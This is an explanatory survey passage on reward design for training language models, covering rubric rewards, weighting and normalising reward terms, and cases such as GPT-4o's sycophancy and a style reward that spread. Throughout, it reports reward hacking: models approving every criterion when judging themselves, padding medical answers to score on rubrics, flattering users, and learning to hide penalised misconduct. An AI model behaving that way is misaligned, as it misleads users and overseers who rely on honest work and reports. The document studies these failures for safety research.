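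Outsiders can test whether a model obeys a rule more easily than whether it has good judgement. They know little about how Claude's constitution shapes the model. The legal scholar Yuval Shany welcomes the constitution's openness about priorities but notes that it gives little information about its role in training (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). He also finds the section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines brief and abstract.

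Azar reports that Anthropic uses the document to create training data and to rank responses. This ranking resembles the 2022 comparisons, so a principle about judgement can still become a score that a model learns to satisfy superficially, as happened with the boilerplate. Explaining the reasons for a rule may help the model generalise, but it is still hard to measure whether the model has understood them.

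### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check medical advice or an explanation of a research field. For such tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a checklist written for one particular prompt. A language model acting as judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

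R = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. OpenAI added its rule scores to a helpfulness reward, which could still account for qualities that no rule mentioned. In rubric training, the criteria are often the whole reward, so qualities they leave out don't affect it.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain why a checklist can still work better than one overall verdict. Suppose a user wants exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements earns a reward of 2/3 instead of 0, so the model learns from partial progress. Averaging also reduces random errors. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of ten independent verdicts has at most 0.025. But a judge's errors are seldom fully independent,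 and the model also earns reward for incomplete answers. In tests on instructions of this kind, checklist rewards raised accuracy by up to 11.1 percentage points.

Dash and colleagues also let the model judge its own responses, which removed the need for a separate judge. The model then learned to answer "yes" to almost every criterion. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent within 400 steps. To stabilise training, the researchers trained the model on correctly labelled judgements and penalised it for approving everything.

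### How models game a rubric

A model in training can also fool a separate judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 steps, they had three leading language models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table shows how often all three disagreed with the judge.

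| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the model gained from the weak judge was undeserved. The weak judge's most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as many.

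Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without outside judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference is an estimate of a KL divergence, and it shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three outside models' score, even though the training reward kept rising.

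Some of the problem remained even with a better judge. After medical training with the strong judge, the three outside models chose the trained model's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when they did not. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

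Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics explains this. The rubrics put about 90 percent of their weight on things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good one should mention. Their evidence is a correlation, and they trained each model only once.

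*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Suppose a patient needs an ambulance, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight. Three concern the emergency: telling the patient to call an ambulance, naming the warning signs, and telling the patient not to drive. The other two are advising the patient to drink water and to book a follow-up. An answer that omits only the ambulance scores 0.8, while a safer answer that covers the whole emergency and nothing else scores 0.6.

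In the experiment, training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. For the appropriateness score, a separate language model judged whether the answers met criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. In one case, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

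The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice removed only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording could change the score. Designers could run the same test on a new rubric with little effort.

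### How well the repairs work

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares several repairs on the same medical questions. The most successful, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the ambulance example, the three emergency criteria could form one group. The answer without the ambulance would then score 0.4, below the other answer's 0.6. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the response does something such as delaying urgent care.

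| Model or repair | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups only | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (groups and failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights and shortening the answers did almost nothing. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by returning the model nearly to its untrained state, which also removed its gains. ProRubric recovered less than 40 percent of the loss. ProRubric still adds its groups' scores together, so the model can still earn more reward by writing more, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's.

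These results do not rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. If adding up the criteria were the only fault, grouping the same criteria should have recovered more than a third of the loss. The damage also depends on the subject. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate good answers from the same medical dataset, without any reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above every rubric-trained model. But imitation made the model worse at difficult science questions.

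Another fix is to make the rubric less predictable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the usual way. Quality, as scored by a judge too expensive to use throughout training, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72 percent. In science, quality fell about 22 points from its peak. Many late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

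They then removed a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for every response to a prompt so that the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only some of the time. With half the criteria removed, average quality late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Removing similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a trick could still earn reward through a near-duplicate of the removed criterion.

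Random removal slowed the decline, but quality in science still fell 16 points from its peak. The peaks hardly changed, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better science model than continuing to train with random removal. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's responses differ. Late in training, it did worse than no change at all, possibly because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

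*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such repairs leave the faults in the rubric, and tries to correct those faults before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the requirements the original rubric was meant to express.

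## How are the weights between terms chosen?

Designers usually choose a weight with a sweep, training a model with each of several values and keeping the one that does best in an evaluation. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared weights for the KL penalty by how highly people rated the models' answers. Weights of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting weights from 0.2 to 0.4 for a model that had to combine several writing styles. The researchers discarded any run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because in their experience such runs tended to hack the reward with repetitive text.

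A weight that works well in one project is a poor guide to the next, partly because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward. The best policy under a KL penalty depends on r/β, so if one reward model's scores are ten times as large as another's, β must also be ten times as large to have the same effect. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the reference model.

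Sweeps also require many training runs. Trying five values for one term takes five runs, and trying every combination of five values for three terms takes 125. Designers also need an evaluation they trust more than the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a weight based on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, but designers still have to estimate that correlation.

### Tuning by trial and error

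Much tuning is less systematic than a sweep. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 percent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then tested how well trial and error works in a small gridworld. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

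The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how often the agents ate. When they retrained the agents with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this task. In 53 percent of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward was not the intended one in every layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but the agent adds up its rewards over 200 steps, and it gets the highest total by staying at the water and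 drinking.

Booth and colleagues also checked for overfitting, meaning that a reward suits one algorithm or its settings but not others. They examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The study covered only one simple task, but it gives designers a reason to repeat a sweep whenever they change the training method.

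Hand-tuned weights can also imply priorities that nobody holds. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted a weighted sum of several terms by trial and error. Of the nine reward functions that the researchers could score, seven ranked crashing halfway through a drive above leaving the car parked.

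Suppose a completed drive earns 10 points, half a drive earns 5 and a parked car earns nothing. With a crash penalty of 4, crashing halfway still earns 1 point. A penalty of 105 makes that crash worth −100, but driving still scores better on average than staying parked if the car completes more than ten trips per crash. Raising that threshold to 100,000 trips requires a penalty of about a million. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards. Even under the strictest, driving would score better than staying parked with up to 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

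Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If a car still crashes on half its trips, a penalty of a million would lead it to stay parked. The weight that makes a car careful without stopping it from driving therefore depends on how well it already drives. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the full value as the car improves.

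### Holding a quantity at a target

Instead of choosing a weight, designers can choose the result they want from it and let the software adjust the weight. Ziegler and colleagues did this because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. After each round of training, their controller calculates

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

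and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. Suppose the target is 8 nats. If the policy is at 12 nats, the error is 0.5, which the controller cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent. If the policy is at 8.4 nats, β rises by only 0.5 percent.

The limit prevents sudden jumps in β, but it also makes the controller slow, since doubling β takes at least 35 rounds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to fall midway through training. The policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL penalty outweighed the reward. Without a penalty, the reward rose higher, but the policy moved much further from the original model.

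*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) uses a similar method for the entropy bonus. It gives two reasons why a fixed weight α is hard to choose: the size of the rewards differs between tasks, and it also changes during training as the policy improves. The designers instead set a minimum average entropy H_target, and the software repeatedly updates the weight:

α ← α − η(H − H_target)

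Here H is the policy's current average entropy and η is a small step size. α falls when the policy is more random than required and rises when it is less random. Only the average has to meet the target, so the agent can act almost predictably where one action is clearly best and explore more where the best action is unclear.

With automatic adjustment, designers don't have to choose the weight, but they still have to choose the target entropy, which is easier to interpret. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater robot to follow a pipeline, sets the target to −1.8. (Entropy can be negative when actions vary continuously.) It also keeps α from falling below 0.018, so that the bonus never disappears. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training to make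 the policy less random.

### The weight as the price of a constraint

The weight α in soft actor-critic is an example of a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the designers want the highest average reward E[R] for which an average cost E[C], such as the share of harmful answers, is at most d. They train the policy to maximise

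E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

and after each round they update the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it is within it, but it never becomes negative.

Suppose a language model can give either a cautious or a harmful answer to a request. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the harmful answer earns 1 point more for helpfulness. The designers use a KL penalty with a weight of 1 and allow harmful answers 10 percent of the time. By the formula for the best policy, the odds of a harmful answer are e^(1−λ). The table shows three updates with η = 4, assuming each round of training reaches the best policy for the current λ.

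| Round | Weight λ | Harmful answers | Update to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 4 × (0.731 − 0.1) = +2.52 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 17.9% | 4 × (0.179 − 0.1) = +0.32 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 13.7% | 4 × (0.137 − 0.1) = +0.15 |

The weight λ is then 2.99, and the model gives harmful answers 12.0 percent of the time. With more rounds, λ settles at 3.20, where exactly 10 percent of answers are harmful. This final weight is the rate at which the model's score could rise as the limit is relaxed. If the designers raised the limit from 10 to 11 percent, the model could gain about 0.03 points, which is 3.20 times the extra 0.01.

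The step size η still needs tuning. With η = 20, the first update raises λ to 12.6 and the model almost entirely stops giving harmful answers. The weight then falls by at most 2 per round and takes five rounds to return to about 3.2. Those rounds could cause a lot of over-refusal in a real model.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a clear, complete answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. They used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model also learned from labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, so its score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The multiplier then adjusted the balance between reward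 and cost during training. After three rounds of data collection and training, people rated the 7-billion-parameter model as both more helpful and less harmful than before. Dai and colleagues also report a better balance than with a fixed weight.

In the same year, Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to guard against reward hacking. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which tested the method, designers first find the score beyond which a proxy reward stops tracking true quality. They then train the model to reach that score and stay there, using the multipliers as weights on the proxies. The multipliers can range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight pushes a score back down if it overshoots. The 2025 researchers first kept the multipliers in this range with a smooth function called tanh, but the weights reacted too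 slowly and stayed high long after the model had met a constraint. They cut off values outside the range instead. To find the critical score, they trained without a KL penalty and compared the proxy with a gold reward model, which designers outside such experiments don't have.

More recent work changes how the weight is updated or what the limit means. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, updates the logarithm of λ so that the weight stays positive. It also divides the training signal by 1 + λ to prevent a large weight from causing very large updates. At λ = 3.2, helpfulness gets 24 percent of the weight and harm gets 76 percent. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the policy and the multiplier tend to circle the solution instead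 of settling on it. It gives a proof that the final policy converges, which matters because developers release one model, not an average over the training run.

According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

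*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. In principle, a fixed weight can enforce a limit exactly if the penalty applies only to the amount above the limit. In the example above, any weight over 3.20 on that excess would hold harmful answers at 10 percent. The designers would not need to know the exact threshold, only a number that is certainly higher, although a very large penalty can make training unstable.

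### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose the designers score helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 1. One policy helps with everything, including crimes, and always scores (1, 0). Another always refuses and scores (0, 1). A third gives careful but limited help and always scores (0.4, 0.4).

If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the fully compliant policy scores w, the policy that always refuses scores 1 − w, and the careful policy scores 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the careful policy. A sweep over w would switch directly from the fully compliant policy to the one that always refuses, and the designers might conclude that no intermediate policy exists.

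A Lagrange multiplier does not solve this problem if the limit applies only on average. Suppose average harmlessness must be at least 0.3. The best solution uses the compliant policy 70 percent of the time and the refusing one 30 percent of the time, which gives an average helpfulness of 0.7 and an average harmlessness of 0.3. The careful policy also meets the limit but is less helpful. If the software can't mix policies, the weight swings around the value at which the two extreme policies tie.

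If harmlessness must be at least 0.3 in every episode, the compliant policy always breaks the rule, and any mixture that includes it sometimes does. The careful policy is then the most helpful one allowed. Designers can express this rule by subtracting λ from the helpfulness score of each episode whose harmlessness is below 0.3. The three policies then score 1 − λ, 0 and 0.4, so any λ above 0.6 selects the careful one. The total is still a weighted sum, but the second term now counts violations instead of adding up harmlessness, so a very harmless episode can no longer make up for a harmful one.

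Dai and colleagues faced the same choice. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth response is very harmful. A setting in their method makes the limit stricter, which leaves less room for such trade-offs but does not rule them out.

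### How normalisation changes the weights

Training software can change the balance between terms even when the designers leave the weights alone. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is its total reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group a similar influence on training, however large or small the differences between its rewards.

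Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a short answer earns an extra 0.1. In one group of four long answers, two are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In another group, all four answers are correct and two are short, so the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1. In both groups, the advantages are +0.87 for the better two answers and −0.87 for the others. Being short counts as much in the second group as being correct does in the first, although its weight is a tenth as large. As the model improves and more groups contain only correct answers, the length term gains influence even though its weight stays the same.

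*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a related loss of information. Suppose a group has two responses, scored with two rewards that are each worth 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better response then meets both goals instead of one.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately:

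1. For each reward, the software calculates the advantages within the group.
2. It multiplies them by the designers' weights and adds them up.
3. It normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

For totals of 0 and 2, the advantages after the second step are −1.41 and +1.41, twice the size of those for totals of 0 and 1. In the group of four correct answers, the length term now contributes only ±0.087, so its weight of 0.1 has the intended effect relative to correctness.

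In a test on using software tools, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with GDPO and five times with GRPO. With GDPO, it was right 32.8 percent of the time on average and used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent with GRPO. A simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, also separates some of the cases that GRPO merges, but the model trained with it never learned the format.

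The evidence from smaller projects is less favourable. Verma normalised five rewards separately for his search agent, covering correctness, use of the retrieved text, number of searches, repeated queries and invalid commands. None of the four versions he tried did better than adding the rewards up before normalising. This is weak evidence against normalising rewards separately, because one run crashed, another ran out of memory, and Verma notes that his method, though also called GDPO, is not NVIDIA's.

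Verma attributes the result to correlated rewards. An agent that searches well tends to give better answers but also makes more searches, so the separate signals partly cancel out. Normalising each reward can make this worse, because it gives a small penalty that hardly varies the same spread as correctness before the weights apply. He expects this normalisation to work better when the rewards are independent. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) nevertheless uses NVIDIA's version to train an agent that searches and reasons.

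### Making one reward depend on another

Even correctly applied weights may not make a model prioritize the more important goal. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit is much easier to meet than answering correctly. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped at first.

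In a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had surprisingly little effect on how often answers to AIME problems were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

Liu and colleagues got better results with a gate that gives a short answer the length point only if it is also correct. Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1 point. With it, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2, so any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME.

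| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate improved on the original model's accuracy, and it still made most answers short enough. The gate also made the weights more useful, since the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the researchers lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25.

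A gate that is either open or closed gives no credit to an answer that is almost right. Verma, who adopted gating after his agent exploited a plain weighted sum, used a gate that opens gradually:

total = F + F·σ(F)·A

F measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ(F) is 1/(1 + e^−F). A is the weighted sum of the other rewards and penalties. The factor F·σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. So if the answer is completely wrong, the agent can no longer earn reward for citing its sources or searching efficiently.

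The same gate also removes the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so that answer scores 0 however many pointless searches came before it. A perfect answer scores 1 + 0.73A. Gated penalties need an upper limit, because if they pushed A below −1.37, a perfect answer would score less than a completely wrong one.

Gating also fails if the model almost never succeeds at a task, because the other terms then stay switched off and the model learns nothing from them. For such tasks, Verma recommends first training the model on good examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems.

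### Learning how far to trust an added reward

In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) let the software learn the weight of an added reward from its results. They start with a primary reward, which measures success at the task, and an auxiliary reward, which expresses the designers' ideas about how to achieve it. In a simple version, the agent trains on

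f(s, a) + φ₂·r_primary(s, a) + φ₃·r_auxiliary(s, a)

where f is a learned function of the state s and action a, and φ₂ and φ₃ are learned weights. Training has two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on the blended reward. At the outer level, the software scores that policy by the primary reward alone and adjusts f and the weights to improve the score. If the auxiliary reward leads the agent astray, the outer level can reduce φ₃ to zero.

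Ignoring the auxiliary reward could be a good solution at the outer level, but it would lose any useful guidance it provides. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the software learn the discount factor as well, and favour blends that work with a low one. A low discount factor makes the agent focus on immediate rewards, so these blends must give useful feedback straight away. Retraining a policy for every small change in the weights would take too long, so the software estimates how the trained policy would respond, assuming that the inner training has settled. The method performed well even with badly chosen auxiliary rewards, in tasks ranging from small examples to complex control problems.

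This approach is safe only if the primary reward is right. In the cleaning robot example, the robot earns 8 points on the original score without the penalty for touching the vase and only 7 with it, because it then takes the rug route. An outer level that judged policies by the original score would therefore set the penalty's weight to zero, and the robot would go back to knocking over the vase directly. Software can learn the weight of a training aid from the existing objective, but learning the weight of a repair requires other evidence of what the designers want.

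## Have added terms created new exploits in practice?

In earlier examples, an agent rode a bicycle in circles to collect a progress bonus, a large entropy bonus led models to write gibberish, medical models padded their answers to satisfy rubrics, and a small model learned formatting at the expense of correct answers. Added terms have also caused problems in products that millions of people use. The evidence about causes is usually weaker for these products, because developers change many things at once and rarely retrain a model to test an explanation.

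### Weakening a reward that worked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

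Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward puts a frank answer 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.12 points. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.18 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.06 points ahead, so training starts to favour it.

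OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The new thumbs reward probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI does not report retraining the model without it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it mattered. OpenAI also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a trial with a small number of users went well. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one measure, so this one was poorly suited to revealing a fault in a reward built from the same kind of data.

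### A reward for style that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select if they wanted a playful, enthusiastic style. After GPT-5.1 launched in 2025, "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The habit grew with later models.

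Responses in the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The personality's instructions could explain part of this, because they asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI therefore compared the Nerdy reward's scores for responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the responses with those words tended to score higher.

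OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as the mentions increased in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. Developers also reuse a model's responses as examples for later training, which creates a feedback loop. The reward makes the creatures more common, some of the responses containing them become training examples, and the next round of training makes them more common still. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

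OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added another patch, an instruction in the prompt for its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions. This changes what Codex writes without changing the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

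The causal evidence is stronger than in the sycophancy case because the audit held the task fixed and examined one reward at a time. The audit showed that the reward favoured the creatures. The evidence for how they spread is less direct, since OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward to see whether they still appeared. The damage was slight, but a similar reward for a less noticeable habit could have gone undetected for longer.

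### Penalising length

Wang and colleagues describe exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that rewards rose largely because responses got longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting models. The bias toward length came mainly from the reward models, which had learned it from human preference data.

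A length penalty, the obvious fix for padding, also removes useful detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to prefer a thorough explanation with supporting evidence, which tends to be longer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests a length correction in DPO, a method that trains directly on preferences. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human ones. With or without the correction, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its reference. The corrected model did better when the comparison adjusted for length, but close to the reference it won fewer unadjusted comparisons than the uncorrected model. The researchers conclude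 that the correction did not relieve over-optimisation and suggest, based on one model size and one task, that it "might even exacerbate it".

In the same study, length explained more of what a model had learned when the model was smaller or the KL limit was tighter. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features such as length. If so, a strong KL penalty could make a length bias worse.

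Developers have also tried to remove the bias from the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they wrote a correct answer of ordinary length, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity, favoured short answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

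The clearest evidence that a length penalty can create a new problem comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions also fell, from 56 to 41 percent, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a designer who checked only those would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

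Without a length penalty, RLHF left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change, which its designers had not intended. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it redirected training pressure from length to confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, and reward models already tend to score them poorly. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. The length-penalty experiment does not fully rule out a simpler explanation, that shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact.

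Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and explain that standard tests miss it because they usually use a fixed collection of responses, while the trained model writes different ones. On such a collection, one published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when the researchers compared responses to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters when a model generates a response, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original.

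They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference training. None came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. For twelve of them, the papers reported better results from the trained model but did not track what else had changed. Many of the methods may still work well. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them, which Lamparth and colleagues count as another case of substitution.

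### Length penalties in reasoning models

Models that learn to reason from automatically checked answers tend to write too much, which makes them slow and expensive to run. A common remedy is to give a correct answer 1 point minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) shows why this penalty falls most heavily on hard problems.

Suppose a length penalty applies only to correct answers, and a model makes eight attempts at a problem. If two succeed with 1,000 tokens each, the average penalty across the group is for 250 tokens. Each correct answer then loses credit for the 750 tokens above that average, although both are the same length. If all eight attempts succeed with 1,000 tokens, none of them loses credit. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which can offset part of this effect.) The penalty therefore discourages long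 reasoning most on problems the model seldom solves, which tend to need it.

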